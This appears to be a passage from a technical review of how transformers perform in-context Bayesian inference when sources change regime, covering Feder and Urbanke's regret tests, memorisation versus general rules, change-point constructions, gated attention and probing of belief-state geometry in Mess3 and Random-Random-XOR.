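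A stricter test is to train a transformer on sources that never change, then test it on one that does. Feder and Urbanke used tokens that stand for pairs of symbols under a fixed, known assignment, where each half of the pair follows its own transition matrix. After 256 tokens, they replaced one or both matrices. An exact predictor for unchanging sources keeps averaging the old data with the new, so it recovers slowly. The transformer's regret closely followed this predictor's, both in the initial jump and in the slow decline. Theory also implies that two new matrices add twice as much regret as one. This gave a prediction of 0.345 bits per token at token 1,024, and the transformer's figure was 0.350. More than 700 tokens after the change, data from the old source was still making the transformer's predictions worse.

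In another test, the true source was outside the training family. They shuffled the labels so the two halves no longer behaved independently. The exact predictor can't represent such a source, and in theory its regret stays at 2.237 bits per token however long the sequence gets. The transformer's regret after 1,024 tokens was 2.309.

These results suggest that in-context learning is not a general ability to notice change. A network trained by this recipe adapts quickly to changes if its training data contained changes at a similar rate. Otherwise, training has taught it to adapt slowly.

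Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. Every kind of network fell further behind Partition Tree Weighting as the sequences got longer, though the LSTM, with or without a stack, fell behind the least.

Mismatched priors explain part of this decline. Partition Tree Weighting assigns the highest prior probability to a change at the midpoint, which is step 128 in a 256-symbol sequence but step 256 in a 512-symbol one. On one 512-symbol sequence with no changes, the LSTM's performance relative to the reference worsened most around steps 128 and 384, as if it still put extra probability on a change at the old midpoint and at a later multiple of it. On sequences of this length, all the networks except the transformer beat the reference at step 256 when no change occurred there, but gave a change too little probability when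 one did occur.

The transformer's problem looks more like a breakdown in its computation. In an example with no change points, its predictions got worse from about step 256 onward, at positions later than any in its training data.

Researchers call this kind of learned procedure *amortised inference*, in which training does the heavy computation in advance and stores the result in the weights. It works even for sources that have no convenient exact algorithm. But Partition Tree Weighting lets the user set a new sequence length, and it has a regret bound that holds for every sequence. A trained network's prior is fixed in its weights, and researchers have to check its accuracy case by case on data unlike its training data.

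### Memorised tasks or a general rule

Genewein and colleagues drew fresh biases for every sequence, so there was no fixed set of coins for a network to store. Real training data may reuse a limited number of sources. Suppose instead that the engineers pick D coins before training and generate every sequence from one of them. Two Bayesian predictors are then worth comparing:

- The *memorising predictor* has a prior over those D coins alone.
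- The *generalising predictor* has a prior over all the biases that the engineers might have drawn.

The difference matters after a regime change. A memorising predictor needs little data if the new regime is in its stored set, because it only has to identify it, but it may never recover if the regime is not in the set. For example, a predictor that has stored only coins A and B will usually give heads a probability near 0.8 or near 0.2 when the new coin is fair, so its log loss averages about 1.3 bits per flip instead of 1. The studies below used sequences without regime changes, but they show which prior a network applies to a new regime.

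By the log-loss argument, the memorising predictor is optimal because its prior is the true one for the training data, but its advantage can be tiny. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with every bias equally likely. On new sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the first transformer's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower, which is less than 0.01 bits per flip. The corresponding exact predictors differed by 2.290 bits.

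Networks often learn the general rule anyway. Raventós and colleagues (2023) reported that transformers trained on few regression tasks behave like the memorising predictor, while those trained on many behave like the generalising one. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in linear regression, classification and drawing balls from urns. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks first approached the generalising predictor and later moved to the memorising one.

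They explain both patterns by a trade-off between loss and complexity. In their model, the network's forecast is a weighted average of the two predictors, and the log-odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

Here N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. The penalty depends on the size of each predictor's code and data after compression, raised to a fitted power β. Early in training N is small, so the penalty dominates and favours the simpler, general rule. Later the first term exceeds the penalty and favours the memorising predictor. Adding tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex and reduces its loss advantage, so this switch comes later, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

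With three fitted constants (α, β and γ), the model predicted the transformers' outputs with a mean R² of 0.97 in the regression setting and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn setting. The model assumes that only two predictors matter, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it to behaviour on the training tasks, not on new ones.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the timing for the urn problem without fitted constants. With D urns and K kinds of ball, the urns have about DK parameters in total, and a learner can exploit them only after more than about DK training tokens. For 512 urns and 32 kinds of ball, that is about 16,000 tokens. The general rule, which adds one to each count and rescales, needs an amount of data that doesn't depend on D, so with enough urns it is learned first. The timing in one-layer transformers followed both scales.

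Cagnetta and Christensen also object to the word "memorising", because the network stores the urns rather than the training sequences and still generalises to new sequences from those urns. Their objection seems right, but the older label is common.

They conclude that a network must eventually stop using the general rule as the training data grow, unless something limits the network's size or its training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, give evidence of such a limit. They trained small transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains (processes in which the next state depends only on the current one). The more chains they included, the longer the switch to memorising took, and the trend suggests that with enough chains it would never happen. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity to store and retrieve the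 chains.

The speed of learning also matters. With fewer than about 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues' networks memorised without ever reaching the optimal general rule. When they slowed learning of the general rule alone, this threshold roughly doubled, although the data, the architecture and the optimum were the same. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no term for this difference in speed. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random initialisation could either reach the general rule or miss it. So the convergence condition is a real restriction, and we can't tell from the optimum alone which predictor a particular training run will produce.

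Two other results suggest that competition between strategies is only part of the explanation. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that strategies can also help each other form, which may be why in-context learning appears for a while even when another strategy later replaces it. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the effect of task diversity doesn't depend on the transformer architecture. Adding tasks brings the statistics of the training set closer to those of the distribution the tasks are drawn from, which accounts for much of the effect.

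### When the tasks change during training

So far, the set of tasks has stayed the same throughout training. In *Temporal Task Diversity*, Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026) changed it during training. Over 524,000 training steps, the tasks either drifted a little at every step or jumped to new values at random times. Each sequence still came from a single regression task with eight unknown coefficients, so the network had no change point to detect within its input.

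Transformers adopted the general rule with fewer tasks when the set of tasks changed faster. When the set was small and changed slowly, the networks memorised it, replacing old tasks with current ones as the set changed.

To check this, Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues estimated the prior implied by a network's predictions. With coins, the method would start from an empty input, sample a flip from the network's forecast, feed it back in, and repeat. The frequency of heads in a long run is one draw from the implied prior, and many runs give its shape. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) applied this method to transformers trained on eight fixed regression tasks and recovered a prior that matched those tasks. In the networks trained on slowly changing tasks, the implied prior followed the current set for most of training. The method assumes that the network's forecasts settle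 down along each run, but Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues did not check the conditions that would guarantee this.

The result is hard to reconcile with the view that training itself is Bayesian inference. A Bayesian who treats all training sequences as evidence about one fixed rule reaches the same posterior regardless of their order. Over a long run the changing tasks cover the whole distribution, so this learner should settle on the general rule. The transformers instead tracked the current tasks for hundreds of thousands of steps. The total number of tasks seen doesn't explain the results either, because many networks kept memorising after they had seen more tasks than the threshold for a fixed set.

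Two explanations remain. The networks may respond to the number of tasks in recent training steps, or gradient descent may favour rules that it doesn't have to keep relearning. The experiment can't separate them, because faster change increases both the variety of recent tasks and the amount of relearning needed. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues suggest cycling through a fixed pool of tasks, which would cap the variety while still making memorisation unstable. Their data also have a gap where tasks were few and changed fastest. Training there was unstable, and some configurations settled on neither predictor.

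A network's activations can therefore combine the symbols in a prompt almost as Bayes' rule requires for a fixed task, even while its weights lose information about tasks from earlier in training.

### What a matching loss can show

The log-loss argument implies that a network with the lowest possible expected loss on its training distribution makes the same forecasts as exact inference on every sequence that can occur in that distribution. On other data, the network can predict better than exact inference in some places and worse in others, so their total losses may be equal even when their forecasts differ greatly.

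Even on training data, a small average gap can hide a failure just after the source changes. Suppose the source changes every 1,000 symbols, and after each change a network incurs an extra bit of loss on each of ten symbols. Its average loss rises by only 0.01 bits per symbol. A test of regime change should therefore align the sequences at the change point and compare forecasts step by step, as Feder and Urbanke did at 14 points after the switch.

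Neither comparison shows which algorithm the network uses. Feder and Urbanke write that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". Gibson and colleagues found different circuits behind the two kinds of predictor. The general predictor looked up earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what followed them. The memorising circuit averaged information about neighbouring pairs of states into one vector and decoded a forecast from it. Gibson and colleagues then showed, in a simplified model, that this second design can also produce the optimal general forecasts with a suitable architecture. The two designs would then have the same loss on every test sequence, and only examining the network's internals could distinguish them.

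## How can a transformer carry out the update?

The exact filter handles symbols one at a time, because each new belief depends on the previous one. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, and information moves between positions only through attention, once per layer. A four-layer transformer has four rounds of attention, whether its input has ten symbols or ten thousand. It therefore has to reorganise the calculation or approximate it.

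Each layer has one or more *attention heads*. At each position, a head computes a *query* vector and compares it with a *key* vector from that position and every earlier one, producing a match score for each. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses them to return a weighted average of *value* vectors from the same positions. In each layer, attention is followed by a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

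### Replacing the recursion with sums

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, by Dudley, Bi and colleagues, describes a four-layer transformer that approximates the Bayesian forecast for a linear regression with one hidden change point. The input is a list of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a vector of d numbers and yᵢ is a single number. Before the change, yᵢ = w₁·xᵢ plus noise with variance σ². Afterwards, yᵢ = w₂·xᵢ plus noise with the same variance. The coefficients w₁ and w₂ are drawn independently from a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The change is equally likely to follow any of R candidate positions.

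Suppose the task is to forecast y at position t, and candidate k is the hypothesis that the change came right after pair k. Bayesian regression on the new regime needs only three sums over the pairs from k + 1 to t − 1:

A_k = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, b_k = Σ xᵢyᵢ, c_k = Σ yᵢ².

The design computes the forecast as follows.

1. In layer 1, a head with all queries and keys set to zero gives equal weight to every position so far. At position j it returns the averages of xxᵀ, xy and y² over the first j pairs. The MLP multiplies these averages by j, which it reads from the *positional encoding* (numbers in each token's vector that mark its position). The results are the prefix sums P_j.
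2. In layer 2, heads at position t fetch P_k for every candidate. Subtracting P_k from P_{t−1} leaves A_k, b_k and c_k.
3. In layers 3 and 4, MLPs compute the posterior mean of the new coefficients under each candidate, μ_k = (λI + A_k/σ²)⁻¹ b_k/σ². They also compute each candidate's posterior probability α_k, and output the average forecast Σ α_k (x_t·μ_k).

The probability α_k depends on how well the candidate explains the data. For a segment of n pairs with sums A, b and c and posterior mean μ, the log marginal likelihood (the log probability of the y values, averaged over the prior on the coefficients) is

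log p = −(n/2) log(2πσ²) − ½ log det(I + A/(λσ²)) − (c − b·μ)/(2σ²).

With equal prior probabilities, α_k is proportional to the likelihood of the pairs before the change times the likelihood of the pairs after it.

For a small example, let x always be 1, so the coefficient is the average level of y. The y values so far are 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, the noise variance is 1 and the prior variance is 4. The change came after pair 2, 3 or 4. The prefix sums of xy are 2, 4, 6, 4, 2, so for candidate 3 the subtraction gives b = 2 − 6 = −4.

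| Change after pair | Pairs since then | b_k | Estimated new level | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −2 | −0.62 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | −1.78 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | −1.60 | 0.4% |

The weighted forecast for the next y is −1.77.

The terms for pairs before each candidate don't cancel, because the number of those pairs depends on k. The published proof wrongly treats them as cancelling and scores only the later pairs. In this example, that would give candidate 4 a probability of 78%, largely because only one pair would be scored for it. The missing terms can be computed from the fetched prefix sums, so the design still works once the MLP includes them.

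The design needs a head for each candidate because a head returns a single weighted average. A head that fetched two prefix sums would blend them, but the MLP needs them separately to score each candidate. Dudley and colleagues therefore use R + 1 heads in layer 2, with the extra head fetching P_{t−1}, and their vectors grow in size as R × d². If the input reveals the change point, only one candidate remains and a single head is enough. If the change could have come anywhere, the number of heads grows with the length of the input. A more efficient design might need fewer heads.

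The method avoids recursion because, within a regime, the evidence from the pairs can be summed in any order. It would also work for the magician's coins, with counts of heads and tails as the sums. Allowing several changes would require more computation. For example, two changes among 20 possible positions give 190 combinations to score.

The theorem shows that a transformer's weights can be set to keep the error within any given tolerance. It doesn't show that training finds such weights, or that a trained network with accurate forecasts uses this method.

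Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* that training can fail to find a solution the architecture can represent. Each number in their sequences was a fixed combination of the previous two, modulo 127, and the network had to infer which combination was in use. When they trained on four such rules together, none of the network sizes they tried learned all four. A two-layer network with the same architecture did learn all four when they introduced the rules gradually.

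### What trained transformers did

Dudley and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on inputs of 30 pairs. The change point was at a random position from 10 to 20 in training and always at 12 in testing. They averaged the squared error at each step over 5,000 test sequences. They used the positional encoding to give the networks four levels of information.

| Information in the input | Error at the change | Recovery |
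|---|---|---|
| Exact change point, from the start | About the same as with no data | Improves as new pairs arrive |
| Exact change point, but only after the change | Almost ten times higher | Matches the row above one step later |
| Range of possible change points | Almost ten times higher | Takes several more steps |
| None | Almost ten times higher | Takes several more steps |

Networks with advance information about the change also forecast the old regime better, because the others had to allow for the possibility that the change had already happened.

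The last two rows are alike because the "no information" network had learned the range of 10 to 20 from its training data. So every network in the experiment had some information about when a change might come. Testing at 12 rules out the strategy of always placing the change in the middle of the range, but 12 is still inside the range, so we don't know how these networks would have handled a change outside it, such as at pair 25.

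The comparison with exact methods is more informative. The network given a range of possible change points closely tracked Bayesian averaging over those candidates, and the network given the exact change point closely matched a regression fitted only to the current regime. In another version of the task, the new coefficients were roughly the old ones with their signs reversed, so the right response was to reuse the old data rather than forget it. The trained network matched a Bayesian reference that did this, although the theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes independent regimes.

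The second set of tests used dynamical systems, where each state is a matrix times the previous state, plus noise. Each sequence had 40 states, and the matrix changed once, at a random step from 15 to 25 in training and at step 17 in testing. The network without change-point information again stayed close to Bayesian averaging, and the one with full information matched the reference that used only the current regime.

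Dudley and colleagues then tried adding the date of a change to the inputs of a pretrained forecasting model, without retraining it. They used records of infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021, in 30-step episodes around changes of government policy. At each step, the model forecast the next three observations. A feature that marked the distance to the policy change cut the mean absolute error by about 25% at the most affected forecast origins, those shortly before the change. The advantage faded once the model had data from the new regime.

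In a similar test, they forecast the next day's US federal funds rate and S&P 500 index with and without the number of business days to or from the nearest statement by the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Including this number as a plain feature gave the lowest error on both series. Encoding it as sine and cosine waves was slightly worse, and leaving it out gave the highest error.

Both forecasting tests show that announcing a change helps, but they don't show that a model can detect one. In the disease test, even the baseline had a feature that indicated whether the policy would push cases up or down. Chen and colleagues found that their two-layer network learned ten rules when a tag at each step identified the current one, even though the rule could change at every step. When the network had to infer a single rule that held for the whole sequence, it learned only two under joint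 training.

### Forgetting at a steady rate

A cheaper approach is to discount old data by age. Ordinary attention keeps a key and a value for every past token. *Linear attention* leaves out the softmax, which lets it store the whole past in one matrix S of fixed size. *Gated linear attention* also shrinks this matrix at every step:

Sᵢ = λSᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ, with output oᵢ = Sᵢqᵢ.

Here k, v and q are the key, value and query, and λ is now a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, unrelated to the prior above. If the key is x and the value is y, S holds the sum of the products yᵢxᵢ, with older products scaled down. S is like b_k in the earlier design, except that older data fades out gradually instead of being cut off at a sharp boundary. Setting λ to 1 gives plain linear attention, which weights all the products equally.

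As with the discounted coin flips earlier, a constant gate of 0.9 gives an effective window of about ten steps. After an abrupt change, the old regime's share of the total weight takes 7 steps to fall below half and 22 to fall below 10%. A gate of 0.99 has a window of 100 steps. For the magician's coins, it reduces the random fluctuation of the estimate to about a third of what it is with a gate of 0.9, but the old regime's share takes 230 steps to fall below 10%.

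Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) analysed this trade-off in *Learning to Adapt* for regression coefficients that drift according to wᵢ = γwᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ, where eᵢ is a random shock and γ is at most 1. For a single layer and γ below 1, they prove that an idealised form of gradient descent reaches the best possible weights from a suitable starting point. They then derive the error as a function of λ and γ, and in two simplified cases it is lowest when λ equals γ. More generally, the best λ also depends on the size of the shocks, the number of coefficients and the spread of the inputs, but their approximations and experiments put it below 1.

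A short window reduces accuracy in this model even though the labels have no noise. A single layer adds up products instead of solving the regression, so with few terms the sum depends heavily on which inputs happen to be in the window.

In experiments by Qin and colleagues, one gated layer had lower error than two standard filters from signal processing, least mean squares and recursive least squares. The gated layer had an advantage because it had learned from 10 million prompts, whereas each filter started afresh on every sequence and kept the same adaptation setting for every drift rate. Adding layers reduced the error further. Qin and colleagues suggest that different layers track drift over different timescales, but they have no formal theory of this.

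They also replaced the attention in GPT-2 with linear attention and fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of sentences from examples in the prompt. A gate of 0.9 gave higher accuracy than no gate. They attribute this to the changing nature of real data, but the rule for labelling a sentence as positive or negative stays the same throughout each prompt. The gate may therefore have improved accuracy more by helping training than by handling drift.

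### Forgetting when the evidence calls for it

A constant gate discounts the past by the same amount whether or not the latest symbol is surprising. The Bayes-factor rule described earlier discounts it much more after a surprise. To imitate this, a network needs gates that depend on the data.

Many practical gated models compute a separate gate from each token. *Gating is Weighting* (Li, Tarzanagh et al., 2025) shows that one such layer performs a step of weighted gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. When the gate is a single number, the weight on example j is the product of all the gates after j. A gate near zero therefore removes almost all the influence of the examples before it, much as a reset to the prior would.

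The test prompts contained several regression tasks in a row, followed by a question about a related task. When special tokens marked the end of each task, the trained networks learned the best possible weighting in some settings. Without these markers, they did strictly worse. The gate in a single layer depends only on its own token, and one random pair (x, y) isn't enough to identify the task that produced it. Surprise is a mismatch between a token and a forecast from earlier tokens, so a lower layer would have to compute the forecast before a gate could respond to surprise.

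Because no gate exceeds 1, a gated network also can't give an older example more weight than a newer one. The optimality result in *Gating is Weighting* therefore assumes that later tasks are at least as relevant to the question as earlier ones. This assumption fits drift and new regimes, but if an old regime returns, the network can't use the earlier examples from it while ignoring those from the regime in between.

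*Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to ordinary softmax attention, which doesn't have this limitation. The weight on an earlier token is proportional to exp(query · key) times the product of the gates since that token. The token stays in memory, so a strong match can outweigh the discount from the gates. For example, a gate of 0.9 over 100 tokens cuts the weight by a factor of about 38,000, but increasing query · key by 10.5 cancels this.

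Lin and colleagues trained language models with 760 million parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary) on about 48 billion tokens of text. In the examples they plot, one head forgets quickly and attends to nearby tokens, while another barely forgets and attends across the whole input. These models found a planted fact almost perfectly anywhere within their training length of 16,384 tokens, while the recurrent models they tested did poorly. These results show that one network can combine quick forgetting with long memory. They didn't test whether the gates close at a regime change.

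### Beliefs about hidden states

When regimes return, the exact filter multiplies the belief by a matrix for each symbol, and the effect of one symbol depends on all the symbols before it. Attention can't do this in one layer because each head adds up contributions from earlier positions, and in the first layer each contribution depends only on the token at that position.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single layer can do instead. It can start from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and add a separate correction for each symbol:

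belief at step d ≈ P(S_d) + Σₛ [P(S_d | zₛ) − P(S_d)].

S_d is the hidden state at step d and zₛ is the symbol at step s. Each correction is what an observer would conclude from zₛ alone, after allowing for the state changes since step s.

If the magician switches between the two coins with a hazard rate of 0.05, a single head raises the probability of coin A from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3. Each later step multiplies this correction by 0.9, because the magician may have switched coins.

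| Flips | Sum of separate corrections | Exact belief in coin A |
|---|---|---|
| heads | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| heads, tails | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| heads, heads | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| heads, heads, heads | 1.31 | 0.97 |

The sum is close to the exact belief when the evidence is mixed. When the flips agree, it exceeds 1 because it doesn't account for a second head adding less if the first has already made coin A likely. A later stage has to convert the sum back into a probability.

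Piotrowski and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers trained on a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. Each state favours its own symbol, and the source moves to each of the other two states with probability x. The theory predicts that attention to a symbol n steps back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, regardless of which symbols occurred. For x = 0.15, attention should be multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, and the trained network's attention closely followed this curve. The vectors that attention added for the three symbols also pointed towards the corners of a triangle, as predicted. For the first two positions in the sequence, the token embeddings had the opposite sign to the prediction, and the researchers could not explain why.

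Sources with x above 1/3 provide a sharper test. For these sources, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a symbol is evidence for its state at even distances and against it at odd distances. Attention weights can't be negative, so the theory predicts that one head is not enough, and one-head networks did perform worse on these sources. In two-head networks, one head attended to symbols at even distances and the other to symbols at odd distances, and their value vectors pointed in opposite directions.

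After attention, the MLP transforms the sum into something close to the exact belief. Piotrowski and colleagues show that this happens but don't have a formula for the transformation. Their analysis used inputs of at most ten symbols, and the predictions were most accurate when the symbols were not too informative about the states.

Slowly changing sources should be harder. With the magician's coins, nine heads in a row give a sum of 2.34 and a very long run of heads followed by two tails gives 2.36, but the exact beliefs in coin A are 0.98 and 0.43, respectively. An MLP that received only this sum could not separate the two cases. The sum discounts old evidence at a steady rate, whereas the exact filter discounts it most heavily when its odds are extreme.

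More layers can close the gap. The matrices in the exact calculation can be multiplied in any grouping, so a network could combine neighbouring pairs of symbols, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 1,024 symbols, this takes ten rounds instead of 1,024. Dai and colleagues use a tree of this kind to prove that a transformer can approximate the filter with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with input length. Like the regression theorem, their proof shows only that suitable weights exist.

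Trained networks can come very close to the exact update on short inputs. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.68 million parameters learned hidden Markov models from sequences of 20 symbols. The entropy of its predictions (a measure of their uncertainty) differed from the exact value by 0.000075 bits on average. A model of about the same size that was not tuned for the task had an error of 0.049 bits. On inputs longer than those in training, the tuned network's error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 bits at 50.

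The paper seems to overstate its case when it interprets the smooth rise as strong evidence that the network had learned a recursive rule that works at any position. The error at 50 symbols was almost 400 times the error within the training length, and an approximation with limited depth could also get worse gradually. Matching entropies is also a weak test, because an 80% belief in coin A has the same entropy as an 80% belief in coin B.

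### Recalling an earlier regime

The coins have only two known settings. Recall is harder when a network has to learn each regime from the input and resume it later. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a 12-layer transformer on this problem. Each regime was a noiseless dynamical system in which a fixed 5 × 5 matrix turns each state into the next. Each training input interleaved segments from up to 25 systems. A label opened each segment, and a system that returned kept its label and continued from where it had stopped. The labels were random in every input, so the network had to learn from the context which system each one marked.

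To predict the first state after a label returns, the network must use the label to find the right system and that system's last state. From then on, the network can also identify the system from the newly observed state, because only one of the earlier systems would have produced that state.

The network learned to predict the later states first. Its forecasts of the first state stayed poor, then improved abruptly after about 15 million training examples when the input contained one earlier system and about 25 million when it contained five. The network learned to start afresh on a new system much earlier, at about 2 million examples. Before that, data from the earlier systems interfered with its forecasts of the new one.

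Daniels and colleagues then altered the test inputs to find out what the network relied on.

| Alteration | Forecast of the first state | Forecasts of later states |
|---|---|---|
| Label of a different earlier system | Wrong | Almost unaffected |
| All earlier systems reach the same state at the moment of return | Accurate | Much worse |
| Label that has not appeared before, on an earlier system | No better than chance | Accurate until late in training, then worse |
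| Label of an earlier system, on a new system | Follows the label | Starts afresh, as with a correct label |

An exact Bayesian would combine the label with the observed states. The network mostly used the label for the first forecast and the states for the rest. When all the systems passed through the same state, the label still identified the right one, but the squared error on the second forecast was close to 1, compared with about 0.01 normally. Errors stayed high even after another state was enough to identify the system. Labels still had some effect after the first step. Late in training, an unfamiliar label made the network treat a returning system partly as a new one.

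The two kinds of forecast also use different parts of the network. Daniels and colleagues searched for the smallest set of connections that could support each one. Out of 32,936 connections, 200 were enough for the first state and 40 for the second, and the two sets had none in common. Each set did badly at the other's task. The search used a network from an earlier training run and a single arrangement of systems, so the numbers may not hold for other runs or arrangements.

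Checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an openly released language model, showed a similar order of learning. When arbitrary labels marked the languages in a translation prompt, the model learned to continue a translation before it learned to start one. The gap disappeared with the labels "English" and "Spanish", so the difficulty was in working out the task from the prompt rather than in translating.

Recall by label also seems to need more than one layer of ordinary attention. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes a test in which each context has its own list of key–value pairs, and the model must look up a key in the right list. Most of the recurrent models solved it with one layer if their memory was large enough, but the transformer needed two.

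Without labels, the inputs can sometimes indicate which regime is relevant. *Local Linear Attention* (2025) tests a mechanism that fits a small regression around each query, giving more weight to examples with similar inputs. On data where both the inputs and the linear rule changed between segments, it began to outperform other mechanisms as the number of segments grew, although one of them, MesaNet, did better within the first segment. Local linear attention also beat softmax attention and gated linear attention on prompts with shuffled examples. In such prompts, an example's age doesn't indicate its relevance, so discounting old examples can't pick out the relevant ones.

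## Is the belief state represented inside the network?

The designs in the previous section show that a transformer can compute a belief, or something close to one. Testing whether a trained network represents one requires knowing what to look for in its activations. The theory of optimal prediction gives a quite specific target, because it determines where the beliefs for different histories lie relative to one another.

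### The shape of the possible beliefs

A belief over K hidden states is a list of K probabilities that sum to one, so we can draw it as a point. With the magician's two coins, the point lies on a line segment, with certainty of coin A at one end and certainty of coin B at the other. With three states, it lies in a triangle, with certainty of one state at each corner. For any K, the figure is called a *simplex*. Every history corresponds to one point, and the exact filter determines where each new symbol moves it.

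The standard test source, Mess3, has the same design as the three-state source in the previous section, with states and symbols named A, B and C. At each step the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. Each state is a regime. The hazard rate is 0.1, so regimes last ten symbols on average.

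| Symbols so far | Belief in state A | Belief in state B | Belief in state C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, A, B | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 |
| A, A, B, B | 0.097 | 0.887 | 0.016 |

The point starts at the centre, moves close to corner A, and crosses to corner B as evidence for a change builds up. As with the magician's coins, the belief never reaches certainty. The belief in state A levels off at 0.989, even if the run of As never ends.

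In *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020) describe the set of all points that histories can reach, treating each symbol as a function that moves every point in the simplex. Mess3's three functions each squeeze the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Histories that end in A reach points in one copy, and those that end in B, A reach points in a smaller copy inside it. Repeating this without end produces a fractal, a shape built from ever smaller copies of itself.

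The set of reachable beliefs is usually infinite, even for a source with very few states. It can be finite if the current state and the emitted symbol always determine the next state. In Mess3 they don't, because the source can emit an A whether or not it has just switched.

### Reading the beliefs from a transformer

In the founding experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in Mess3 sequences, with inputs of up to ten symbols. The training data contained only the symbols and no information about the hidden states. After training, they recorded the final layer's residual stream, a vector *a* of 64 numbers, for every possible input. They then fitted a linear map to the exact beliefs *b*:

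b ≈ Wa + c.

W and c contain 195 numbers, and the same values had to work for tens of thousands of inputs. When the researchers plotted the mapped activations in the triangle, the fractal appeared. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so each probability was typically off by two percentage points or less.

They ran three checks on this result.

- They repeated the fit at several points in training. The shape emerged gradually, and the error fell along with the network's prediction loss.
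- They fitted the map on a random 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. The error was similar to that of the full fit.
- They shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map again. The best map then sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

The first check is the most informative, since it shows that training improved the match. The second rules out overfitting. The third shows that a linear map can't reproduce the fractal from activations that are unrelated to the beliefs, but this check is easy to pass, because even an untrained network's activations depend on its input.

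It also matters that the network was trained only to predict symbols. The hidden Markov experiment in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, discussed in the previous section, used the exact posterior as the training target, so its high accuracy is not evidence that beliefs arise from ordinary next-symbol training.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the directions they found, which Emneby and colleagues later did on the same network. But there is an earlier problem with the fractal as evidence. For Mess3, the correct probability that the next symbol is A is

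0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state A),

and the same holds for B and C. The forecasts are therefore a copy of the beliefs at 66% of the size, fractal included. Any network that predicts Mess3 well has to produce this shape in its output probabilities, whether or not it holds any other information about the future.

The linear code is still a finding, because a transformer's final layer has to make the *logarithms* of the forecasts available to a linear readout, and this doesn't guarantee that a linear map can recover the probabilities themselves. But Mess3 can't show that the network represents more than its next prediction.

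### Beliefs that differ when the forecasts agree

For that, Shai and colleagues used a second source, Random-Random-XOR. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) shows that any two symbols from this source, taken alone, are statistically independent. Its power spectrum is flat, so a standard frequency analysis would classify it as noise.

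An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can pass through 36 different beliefs. In 31 of them, the observer is still working out where in the cycle the source is. These are the other five:

| What the observer knows | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the next two symbols match |
|---|---|---|
| A new cycle is about to start | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The first bit was 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
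| The first bit was 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The first two bits match | 1 | 1/2 |
| The first two bits differ | 0 | 1/2 |

The first three beliefs give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later symbols. If a network's activations held only the next-symbol forecast, no probe could tell these three apart.

Shai and colleagues could not read the beliefs from any single layer, including the final one, but they could read them from the vectors of all the layers joined into a single vector. They then measured the distances between pairs of beliefs in the fitted representation. The distances between the exact beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), whereas the distances between the next-symbol forecasts accounted for 31%.

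Part of the match with the beliefs is built in, because the researchers fitted the map to the beliefs. However, no map could have produced the match from activations that held only the forecasts, because beliefs with the same forecast would have been mapped to the same point. Random-Random-XOR therefore supports the claim about the future better than the fractal does, though its picture is less striking.

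One weakness of this evidence is that a probe on the joined vector has several times as many inputs as a probe on one layer, which gives it more freedom to fit. The held-out and shuffled checks described above were for Mess3. The check over training was also done for Random-Random-XOR, and the probe's error again fell as the network's loss approached the optimum.

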